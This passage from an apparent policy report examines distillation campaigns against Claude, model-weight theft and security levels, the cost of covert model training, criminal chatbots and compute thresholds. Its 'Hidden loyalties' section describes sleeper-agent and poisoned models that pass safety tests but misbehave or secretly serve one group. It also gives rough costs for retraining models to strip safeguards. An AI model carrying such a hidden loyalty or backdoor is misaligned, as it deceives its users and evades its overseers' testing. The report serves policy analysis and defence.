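Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude. They allegedly used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, mostly about coding and tool use. Moonshot had over 3.4 million, on a wider range of skills that included image analysis and computer use. DeepSeek had only about 150,000, but in some of them it asked Claude to grade answers or write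 out the reasoning behind them.

These figures average roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could easily reach. Anthropic detected the campaigns by comparing accounts, looking for huge numbers of the same narrow kinds of request, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It caught MiniMax before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during that campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

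Anthropic says it traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched data from the Moonshot campaign to the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders can't check this, and Anthropic competes with all three companies. But OpenAI has made a similar accusation. According to Just Security, it told a US House committee in the same month that DeepSeek employees had developed ways round its access restrictions to harvest its models' outputs.

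The campaigns continued after Anthropic exposed them. By September it had disrupted more, from seven Chinese laboratories, and attributed the largest it had ever measured to people affiliated with Alibaba. Some laboratories also bought saved Claude conversations from resellers, whose customers often did not know their conversations were being saved. Others passed their own users' requests to Claude without telling the users, and kept the replies for training. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that one such request, sent to Moonshot's Kimi, concerned the analysis of surveillance video and had links to China's People's Liberation Army.

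On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency alleged in a joint advisory that six companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

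### China's reply

Chinese officials defend distillation as an ordinary way to develop AI. US Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026. According to a US official quoted by Reuters, the regulators called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that after the September advisory, China's Commerce Ministry called the US claims groundless and distillation "a common practice". The ministry also threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

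The officials are right that distillation is common. Anthropic itself calls it widely used and legitimate, and US developers routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions. Reuters found Chinese government documents that encourage distillation in manufacturing, but none that tell companies to distil American models. However, saying that everyone distils does not answer the American complaint, which is about copying without permission and through false accounts.

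The two sides also disagree about how much Chinese developers owe to distillation. The September advisory calls it "the critical core" of these companies' model development, according to WHDH's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3's improvements came from distillation and credits changes to the model's architecture.

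Anthropic says that Z.ai tried to distil Claude while developing GLM-5.3. The model came close to Claude Mythos Preview on a test of hacking skill, but Anthropic never offered Mythos Preview to the public and has seen no attempt to distil it. Unless Anthropic missed an attempt, Z.ai did not copy the skill directly from that model. GLM-5.3 may have learned from Anthropic's public models, and one laboratory's distillation campaign apparently did reach Fable, the most capable of these. Even then, a good deal of the skill probably had to come from Z.ai's own training.

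### When copying leads to misuse

Most of this copying is commercial. A company that distils Claude to make a better coding assistant breaks Anthropic's terms of service and may harm its business, but at that point nobody has used the copy to attack a network or make a weapon. Reuters notes that distillation is not in itself illegal. The thousands of fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's figures are therefore weak evidence of how many people want to do serious harm.

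The copy becomes a route to misuse when it reaches somebody who wants to misuse it. The laboratory might supply it to a military or intelligence service, or publish the weights. Publication matters more for criminals and terrorists, who could not run a campaign of 13 million exchanges themselves but can download the result. GLM-5.3 is a possible example. The Tribune reports that a US government testing centre rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. If distillation contributed to its cyber capability, Anthropic and other closed developers helped to create an open-weight model whose safeguards they could not control.

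A small group with harmful aims has less reason to distil a closed model, because it can fine-tune an open-weight model that already has most of the skills it wants. Distillation is worthwhile mainly for an organisation that wants abilities no open-weight model yet has and can afford the computing power to train on the closed model's outputs.

### Making copying harder

Developers first tried to prevent distillation by hiding their models' reasoning. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that fear of distillation is probably why Google stopped showing users its Gemini models' full reasoning. Hiding the reasoning also keeps honest users from following how the model reached its answer, and copiers have kept trying to extract the hidden text.

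On 12 October 2026 Anthropic announced stronger measures, the first of which control where reasoning data can go. According to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, Anthropic stops its older, less protected models from reading reasoning that newer ones produced. Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 5.5 is available only to the organisation that made the request. API accounts opened since 31 August can't alter certain parts of an earlier conversation with Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5.

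Anthropic also runs a two-stage classifier that looks for attempts to extract the reasoning. The company bans accounts that keep trying, sometimes less than two hours after a campaign begins, and has banned tens of thousands so far. It caps how much other accounts can use. Since 24 September it has charged for some of the requests it blocks, so that copiers have to pay for failed attempts.

The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports Anthropic's claim that copiers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before, a fall of 90–99%. This would be a large effect, but the figure comes from Anthropic's own measurements and no independent auditor has confirmed it. The figure counts only reasoning tokens, and copiers can still train on the final answers, which are less valuable but still of some use. It also covers only Anthropic's service, and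 a copier who finds Claude too difficult to copy may move to another provider.

Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic because of the measures. It puts the rate of false alarms below 0.1%, but honest customers who set off the classifier may now have to pay for the blocked request.

Identity checks help keep copiers from opening new accounts. In February Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which copiers had exploited most often. It also shares technical details of the campaigns with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. Sharing matters because the same resellers often sell access to several companies' models. One network Anthropic found ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its copying requests with those of ordinary customers.

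With limits on bulk use, a provider is much more likely to catch a company trying to match Claude's general abilities than somebody copying one narrow skill. A laboratory that needs millions of exchanges has to spread them over thousands of accounts, and that coordination exposes the copying. The Shanghai project needed only about 5,000 answers, which one ordinary customer might collect over a few weeks.

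### How access limits slow private training

Most controls on a hosted model affect what a person can do while using it, but limits on distillation also affect what a laboratory can later train on its own machines, out of the provider's sight. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, who expects measures against distillation to affect some Chinese laboratories sooner than limits on remote computing power, because these laboratories use American models' outputs in post-training, which improves a model between major releases. The computing limits would mainly affect the large pre-training runs behind a new flagship.

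Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but did not. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. The same person expected new US limits on overseas computing to delay the release further, perhaps into 2027.

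This is one anonymous account, and large training projects often run late for other reasons. Z.ai still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, and says a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. If that is true, losing access to Claude's reasoning slowed Z.ai's largest project without stopping the company's progress.

A provider also loses control over private training once the data have left its servers. It can ban the account that collected five million answers, but it can't delete the answers or the model trained on them. Access limits therefore protect the newest models most, because nobody has yet collected their outputs.

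### Threats of sanctions

The US government has threatened to punish the companies involved. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science and technology policy, accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports. In July the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that if covert distillation amounted to theft, sanctions would be "on the table", along with a place on the Entity List, which restricts what US companies may sell to a foreign firm.

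By November the administration had not carried out this threat. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that officials were instead considering a milder measure, requiring US companies to disclose on their websites any use of Chinese models. The copiers might then lose some American customers, but copying would be no harder.

Z.ai's history is a reason to doubt that the Entity List alone would stop it. According to the Hindustan Times opinion article *China’s Z.ai and America’s Self-Defeating AI Strategy*, the Commerce Department put the company on the list in January 2025 for allegedly helping to modernise China's military, which Z.ai disputed. Z.ai released a competitive open-weight model about six months later and GLM-5.3 the year after. The threat of being listed may have more effect on unlisted companies with a large business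 abroad to lose.

### What a thief gets from stolen weights

Someone who steals the weights gets every ability the model has, including any that its developer withholds from the public. They need no account and can remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning, as with an open-weight model. They also avoid the cost of training, which *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) puts at close to $1 billion for a frontier model. The paper argues that a foreign government might find stealing a model much more attractive than building one.

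The thief still needs powerful hardware to run the model. Developers of open-weight models publish instructions and software for running them, but a thief who steals only the weights may have to work out the model's design and write the software themselves. The thief also doesn't gain the skills and experience that went into making the model, so they can't easily build its successor. Their copy gradually falls behind as the developer releases better models.

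For this reason Delaney and Acharya think the most tempting targets are models still in use only inside the company. A thief who waits until the public release to steal the weights is already months behind. The same reasoning applies to models that a developer offers only to approved users, such as Mythos 5. Restricting access keeps most attackers away from such a model's strongest abilities, but it also makes the weights more valuable to anyone capable of stealing them. Distillation is a poor substitute for theft here, because the copier can't query a model without access to it.

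### How well developers protect the weights

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels, which match the five tiers of thieves described in the first section. A developer at Security Level 1 (SL1) can keep out amateurs, while one at SL5 can withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states, using measures that Delaney and Acharya compare to those protecting nuclear weapons.

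Developers' public claims are much lower on this scale. In its 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5, Google says that the model has "been aligned with RAND SL2", a level meant to stop lone professionals but not a cybercrime syndicate or a state. Delaney and Acharya caution that outsiders can't tell exactly which level each company has reached. Companies have some reason to keep their defences secret, since a detailed list would help a thief, but governments and the public then have to rely on the companies' word.

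Some protections depend on the size of the weights. If a developer limited the data leaving the servers that hold them to one megabyte per second, copying 1,400 gigabytes, the approximate size of Kimi K3's weights in the previous section, would take 16 days. Security staff would have a good chance of noticing. The limit would not stop an employee who could carry out a storage device, so developers also need to restrict who can reach the weights and what they can bring into the building. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reports that, in an earlier version of its safety policy, Anthropic had announced sweeps of its offices for hidden surveillance devices.

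When Anthropic updated the policy in 2025, it promised stronger security before releasing any model that could potentially help a moderately resourced state programme develop chemical or biological weapons. Within a year, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had this capability.

Most known breaches have exposed something other than weights. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models. In July 2025 a staff member at the US Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Delaney and Acharya describe both incidents but do not say that anyone used the leaked access or copied the models. The clearest case of leaked weights is still Meta's LLaMA, which spread in 2023 after Meta shared it with approved researchers. The xAI and LLaMA leaks both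 came from people with permission to use the models, or from others they had shared them with, rather than from elite hackers.

Outside attackers are also taking more interest in proprietary models and source code. WHDH cites a September 2026 report in which Google's threat intelligence group warned that hackers had targeted both for espionage and extortion.

Delaney and Acharya think full SL5 security would cost more than any single company could afford. It would also slow researchers down, because they would have to work on networks cut off from the outside world. A company that did this alone could fall behind less careful rivals. They therefore want the US government to share intelligence about attackers, test companies' defences with simulated state attacks, and help companies reach SL5. They also suggest security clearances for key staff at companies whose models matter to national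 security.

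## Training a dedicated model in secret: what it takes and who can do it

Someone who wants a private model can train one in secret instead of copying or stealing one. How hard this is depends mostly on the kind of model. Training one that could rival the leading general-purpose models would require a site drawing hundreds of megawatts, but a few people with rented machines can retrain an open-weight model for one purpose.

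### What each kind of project needs

Any training project needs chips, electricity, data, skilled staff, money and time. To compare projects, this section makes rough estimates for the final training run only. They assume that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves in training. They also assume that it rents for $2 an hour and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling.

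Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the training compute of frontier language models grows about fivefold each year, which would put the largest runs above 10²⁷ FLOP by late 2026. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would use about 290,000 of these chips for 100 days, draw about 400 megawatts and cost about $1.4 billion in rent. Leading developers often own newer, more efficient chips, so they probably pay less.

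A large budget doesn't guarantee a good model. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that training at this scale takes talented researchers, partly because dividing the work among more and more chips creates bottlenecks. Data is expensive too. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it, according to Anson Ho's February 2026 article for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

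Enough chips for a secret frontier project exist outside the leading AI labs, but they belong to many owners who bought them for other work. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta together probably used less than half. A government or a large cloud company might pass off a training run as ordinary business, but anyone else would have to assemble the chips and keep suppliers, builders, the power company and a large staff quiet.

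A narrow model can be far smaller. Pilz and colleagues cite the protein-structure program AlphaFold, which took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3. One of the chips described above could do that training in three days for about $140. A biological model with 10,000 times as much training compute would need about 290 chips for 100 days and cost $1.4 million, still a thousandth of the frontier figure.

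Retraining an open-weight model starts from a system that already works. O'Brien and colleagues used up to 300 million tokens to attack their filtered models. Training a model of GLM-5.3's size, with 320 billion parameters, on that many tokens would take at most about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, since training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. That comes to 400 chip-hours, or about $800. Teaching a model a difficult skill through reinforcement learning can take much more compute, but even a thousand times as much would cost less than $1 million.

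| | Frontier general model | Narrow biological model | Retrained open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 10²⁷ | 10²⁰ to 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁰ to 6 × 10²³ |
| Chips and time | 290,000 for 100 days | 1 for 3 days, up to 290 for 100 days | 64 for 6 hours, up to 170 for 100 days |
| Power | 400 megawatts | 1.4 to 400 kilowatts | 90 to 240 kilowatts |
| Chip rental | $1.4 billion | $140 to $1.4 million | $800 to $800,000 |
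| Data | Trillions of words, plus expensive specialist tasks | Biological sequences and laboratory measurements | A smaller collection for the chosen purpose |
| Staff | A large specialist organisation | A small team that knows both biology and machine learning | One or a few competent engineers |

A retrained open-weight model is usually the easiest to keep secret, even though the smallest biological models need less computing power. Many companies adapt open-weight models for harmless reasons, so downloading one and training it for a few hours attracts no attention. Building a new biological model takes rarer skills and more experimentation, and more people are likely to know about it.

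### Biological models

Rules based on training compute work poorly for biological models. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, except for those of specialised biological models. Their example is a model that predicts how viral proteins interact with a host, which could help someone develop a biological weapon without taking much compute. A compute threshold set to catch frontier language models would miss it.

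Low computing costs don't make such a model easy to build. According to Pilz and colleagues, the supply of high-quality data largely determines how well models perform in many specialised fields. A developer can download huge numbers of genetic sequences, but a sequence alone doesn't show how an organism behaves. Somebody has to measure that in a laboratory, and few people have measured the most dangerous properties. A state programme with its own laboratories could produce such data, while a small group would mostly have to rely on published data.

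The model's output is also only a prediction. Anyone who wanted to use one of the toxic molecules from the drug-discovery program described in the first section would still have had to make it. A secret biological model is therefore most useful to people who already have a laboratory and the training to judge its suggestions. A novice would probably get more from a general-purpose model that can explain things and answer questions.

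### How quickly the cost falls

Training a model to a given level of performance gets cheaper every year because chips improve and developers find ways to use less compute. GPT-5, for example, probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 but does better on a range of tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

If hardware gets *h* times better per dollar each year, and algorithms need *a* times less compute, the cost falls by a factor of *h* × *a* each year. The time it takes to fall to a hundredth is:

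Years = ln 100 ÷ ln(*h* × *a*)

A reasonable value for *h* is 1.37. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives about 1.3, and Pilz and colleagues report a doubling every two years, which is 1.41 per year. For *a*, the usual figure is 3, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Together these divide the cost of a fixed capability by about 4.1 each year. A $100 million run would cost $24 million after one year, $6 million after two and $1 million after about 3.3.

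Other estimates of algorithmic progress are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts it at about 6 times a year. Anson Ho's best guess in 2026, which includes post-training, was 10 times. An estimate of 16 to 60 times comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

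| Source of the algorithmic estimate | Algorithmic gain per year | Total fall in cost per year | Years from $100 million to $1 million |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3× | 4.1× | 3.3 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 8.2× | 2.2 |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 13.7× | 1.8 |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 21.9× | 1.5 |
| MIRI, weighted mean | 60× | 82.2× | 1.0 |

The last two columns are calculations rather than forecasts. They are based on the assumption that both trends continue and that the person training the model has access to all the improvements.

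Actual prices have fallen at about the slowest of these rates. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the price fell by a factor of about 3.8 each year. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing for GPT-3 in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price, a fall by a factor of about 3.2 each year. Both examples are old, and progress may have sped up since.

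### Why the estimates differ so much

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The estimate of 3 times a year covers pre-training from 2012 to 2023, while MIRI's analysis covers 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. MIRI's analysis also measures "catch-up" progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's level falls. This measure is more relevant to a secret project trying to reproduce a known capability.

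MIRI picked a level of capability, found each model that reached it with less compute than any before, and drew a line through those models to estimate how fast the compute required was falling. The the slope varies with the level chosen. The median slope implies that the compute required falls by a factor of 16 a year, and an average using the author's own weights gives a factor of 60. The author expected a factor of about 20 over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Ho warns that lines like these often rest on a handful of models, and some imply absurd rates, such as a factor of 30,000 a year.

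Ho and colleagues instead placed 179 models on one capability scale, using their results on 38 tests. They assumed that:

Capability = *k* × log(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability rises with compute, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. Comparing models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The result is sensitive to *k*. Using the Llama 2 models alone gives a factor of 4 a year, and using the Llama 3.1 models alone gives 20. Across all three families, the plausible range is 1 to 50.

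Better data may account for much of what researchers call algorithmic progress. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the original training compute. That saving depends on having a stronger model to learn from. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate, so an attacker training in secret might train a student with less compute than their estimate implies, if the attacker can collect a closed model's answers or use a good open-weight model as the teacher.

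### Small projects may gain less

The calculation assumes that better algorithms save the same proportion of compute on a small project as on a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) gives evidence against this assumption. Earlier work had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed the main innovations from small models one at a time and added published estimates for other innovations. Together, these could account for less than a hundredfold improvement at small scales.

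They attribute most of the missing progress to a few changes that help more as training gets larger. The most important was the move from LSTMs, an older type of language model, to the transformers that developers use today. According to Ho's article, they found that a transformer needs 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern holds, someone with a small budget gets only part of the benefit, and the cost of matching a frontier model falls more slowly than the table suggests.

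The evidence is inconclusive. Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments at no more than about 10¹⁸ FLOP and extrapolated to 10²³, at least about 100,000 times as much compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* looked for the same effect in historical data and found it negligible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favoured large training runs, but adds that developers limited to a fixed amount of compute might get better at using small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. A country cut off from advanced chips would have a strong reason to try this.

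Developers have also become more secretive. Pilz and colleagues observe that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) acknowledges that such secrecy could substantially slow smaller developers, though they would still catch up in the long run as long as some progress is shared. A secret project also has to pay for failed experiments and staff, and salaries don't fall fourfold every year, so its full cost will probably fall more slowly than the cost of its final training run.

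### Cheaper access and a moving frontier

Ho describes the fear behind these calculations, which is that soon after frontier models become good enough to help novices develop biological weapons, novices might be able to afford to train such models themselves. Pilz and colleagues make a useful distinction here between an "access effect", in which more people can afford a given level of performance, and a "performance effect", in which everyone gets better performance for the same money.

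They illustrate this with a large developer, a medium-sized company and an individual, none of whom can yet build a model with a certain dangerous capability. As training becomes more efficient, the large developer reaches that capability first, then the company, then the individual. By the time the individual succeeds, the large developer is well ahead. In reality the gap can grow faster, because the largest developers also keep spending more.

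Whether this lead protects anyone depends on the type of harm. In hacking, a stronger model can find and help repair flaws before an attacker with a weaker one exploits them. In biology, the lead may be worth little. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a somewhat weaker one. Falling costs are most dangerous in cases like this, where an attacker needs only a model that is good enough for the job.

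Most attackers can wait for someone to publish a capability instead of training a model themselves. At the rates in the table, the cost of training a $100 million model takes between one and more than three years to fall to $1 million. Open-weight developers have recently matched closed models' hacking skills within about four to seven months, so someone with $1 million could normally download the capability sooner than they could train it. Covert training from scratch makes most sense for capabilities that nobody is going to publish, or for people who can't wait.

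Large training runs will also become more common. Extrapolating current trends, Epoch AI expects around 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. These figures cover only notable, publicly announced models, so they exclude secret ones. A government looking for an undeclared run of that size would have many more legitimate ones to rule out.

### Criminal chatbots

Criminals have sold "dark" chatbots, without the usual restrictions, since at least 2023. The sellers often present them as purpose-built models, but the known examples suggest that they reuse existing models, which is cheaper. WormGPT, one of the first, appears to have been an adapted version of GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021. Xanthorox relied on jailbroken commercial services.

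Renaming someone else's model makes commercial sense. The seller's customers want a chatbot that answers their questions, and they can't easily check where the answers come from. Training a competitive model would cost far more, and the result would probably be worse. Now that people can download thousands of open-weight models with their refusals removed, a seller has even less reason to train its own.

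Police and security companies need to know what a criminal service runs on before choosing how to act against it, because only a hosted model has a provider that can cut the service off.

No criminal group is publicly known to have trained a competitive general-purpose model from scratch. This is only moderate evidence that none has, since a group that kept its model to itself would leave far fewer traces than one selling subscriptions. But criminals motivated by profit have cheaper options, and almost all of them would struggle to justify the cost of a frontier model.

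### Evidence on state programmes

States are much more likely to have the money, staff and laboratories to train a model in secret, but there is little public evidence that any has done so. The military cases described earlier mostly involve models that other people built. They show that people doing military work want models they can control, but not that a government has secretly trained a frontier model.

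The absence of a public case is weak evidence that no secret programme exists. A successful state programme would be classified, and an intelligence agency that discovered one might keep quiet to protect its sources. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* mentions concerns that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea may rapidly catch up with American AI. Those concerns are about what the four states could do, and the article gives no evidence that any of them is training a model in secret.

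On 22 June 2026, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a warning. Some coverage made the warning sound as though it concerned purpose-built models. According to the headline of TechRadar's article on the warning, *'Act now': Five Eyes warns that AI models specialized for cyber attacks* (Fadilpašić, 2026), such models are only months away.

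The agencies did not write that. In the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), as published by the US National Security Agency, they expected "frontier AI models" to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and added, "The timeline is not years, it is months." They did not mention specialised hacking models, secret training or any particular country's programme. Most of their advice was to install updates faster, replace old systems, limit access and prepare for break-ins.

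CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* interpreted the warning as a forecast that advanced hacking abilities would become broadly available to the public within the year. The agencies didn't write that either, but it is a reasonable reading, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3 about two months later. CyberScoop notes that the agencies cited no secret sources. The warning is therefore good evidence that officials expected capable models to change hacking soon, but almost no evidence about covert training.

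### Models that developers keep to themselves

The organisations that already train powerful models openly are the best able to train one without the public knowing. Delaney and Acharya point out that companies keep every leading model internal for months before release. In August 2025 OpenAI had a model that had reached gold-medal standard in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, and planned to keep it internal for months. Google had an internal coding assistant trained on the company's own data.

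Much of this secrecy is ordinary business confidentiality. Developers need time to test a model, and they don't announce every experiment. Secrecy becomes covert training when a developer conceals a model from the authorities or the public, for example by denying that it exists or leaving it out of a required disclosure. Delaney and Acharya expect the incentive to keep models private to grow as AI gets better at AI research, because a company would gain more from using such a model than from selling it to competitors.

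METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, argues that testing a model just before release comes too late to prevent several kinds of harm. Before then, thieves may steal the model, or employees may misuse it for ideological or practical reasons. The model may also pursue goals its developers never intended, which could happen even during training.

METR compares this with research on dangerous pathogens, where laboratories must take precautions long before anyone uses the results. It also points out that a company can reverse a deployment by ending public access to a hosted model or stopping its staff from using it, but once the model has been trained, thieves can steal the weights even if nobody is using them. Training a model therefore already means accepting some risk, and a company that trains in secret accepts that risk on everyone else's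 behalf without telling them.

There is a reasonable argument for some secrecy, because a thief is less likely to target a model they have never heard of. METR accepts that concealing a model's existence or abilities gives some protection. It wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before staff use a model widely, forecast what the next model will be able to do, secure the weights first, and disclose dangerous capabilities and the measures they have taken. Developers could still keep technical details private. This would not work on a developer or government determined to lie unless an insider could safely report it, so METR also calls for much stronger whistleblower protection.

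Insiders have an advantage. Developers may keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which are trained to follow instructions but have no added safeguards. An employee with access to one doesn't need a jailbreak. If they wanted to retrain it, a 400-chip-hour job would be tiny compared with the company's normal workload. The company would have to catch it through its own records and access controls, because nobody outside would see anything unusual.

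### Hidden loyalties

A developer might also train a model to secretly serve one person or group while appearing to serve its users. Researchers call this a hidden loyalty. The model could work normally for almost everyone but give worse security advice to a political opponent, or help the person or group it serves with something it would refuse to do for others. This would combine both routes to misuse, since a small amount of covert training could affect everyone who later used the openly deployed model.

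The best evidence that this is possible comes from research on sabotage. Delaney and Acharya describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers built "sleeper agent" models that passed safety tests but misbehaved under specific conditions. In a 2023 study, as few as 100 poisoned training examples were enough to manipulate a model's output. An attacker may therefore not need to control the whole training process.

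A useful hidden loyalty is harder to train into a model than these experiments suggest. A sleeper agent can respond to a simple signal, while a loyal model would have to recognise its master's interests in many unfamiliar situations and conceal what it was doing. A poorly trained model would reveal its loyalty through its behaviour. But the people best placed to attempt this training, senior staff at a developer or officials in a government programme, also have the best models, long periods of private access and some control over how they are tested.

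No widely deployed model is known to have a hidden loyalty of this kind. Ordinary testing could easily miss one, though, because testers would have to reproduce the conditions that trigger it. The risk may also grow as developers use existing models to generate data and help train new ones. Delaney and Acharya warn that one compromised model could corrupt all its successors. Testing the finished model is therefore not enough. Investigators would also need trustworthy records of the data and training that went into it, and of who could change them.

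## Compute rules: training thresholds, customer checks and chip controls

Anyone who trains a frontier model in secret or adapts an open-weight one over a weekend needs chips. Governments can therefore regulate large training runs, require companies that rent out chips to check their customers, and restrict who can buy the hardware. Most current rules target large AI companies or China, so they do much less to constrain a small group with a small project.

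### Why chips are easier to control than data or ideas

Anyone can copy a dataset or a model's weights without taking them from the owner, and a training method can leak in a conversation. But a chip is a physical object, so it can't run in two data centres at once, and a government that stops a sale keeps that chip from the buyer.

Leading AI chips can be counted because only a few companies design them. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) describes a database of sales by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The database put the world's total in January 2026 at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses a chip's performance as a number of Nvidia H100s. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025,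 not counting smuggled chips. These figures are based partly on financial reports and analysts' estimates, but nobody could count training data or good ideas even this roughly.

### Training thresholds

A compute threshold only works if developers and officials can agree on how large a training run is. The standard formula is:

C = 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 comes from the work done for each token. The model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and training takes about four more to work out how to change the weights. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

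6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That puts it above the European Union's threshold and below California's. A developer can do this calculation before training starts, so a rule can apply before anyone knows what the model will be able to do.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026) lists the main thresholds and the duties attached to them. Rahman works at MIRI, whose researchers wrote the strictest proposal on the list. The rental costs in this table are based on the previous section's assumptions about chips and prices.

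| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Chip rental at the threshold | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | $14 million | Safety evaluations and red-teaming of general-purpose models | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | $140 million | Transparency, incident reports and no false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | $140 million, or $140,000 | Reporting the run to the government and disclosing security and risk management practices | Repealed in January 2025 |
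| MIRI proposal | 10²⁴, or 10²³ for fine-tuning | $1.4 million, or $140,000 | An international ban on anything larger | Proposal only |

MIRI's researchers would also allow training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP only if it is monitored, and require the owner of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to register it.

The European and Californian laws depend on developers reporting their own models. If a company trains a model in secret, the regulator has no report to check. The penalties are also small compared with the cost of the project. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million, less than 1% of the cost of renting the chips for a training run at the threshold. Such penalties are unlikely to deter someone who intends to use a model to attack a power grid, because they already plan to commit a much more serious crime than failing to report it.

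Disclosure rules still discourage secrecy somewhat, because they give a company's staff a clear violation to report, and a large company that lies risks losing its reputation and customers. But they mainly help with models that companies deploy openly, because they push developers to look for dangerous abilities that an outsider might misuse. A ban like MIRI's has the same problem with hidden projects, so the proposal includes registering hardware as well as limiting training.

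### What a cloud company can see

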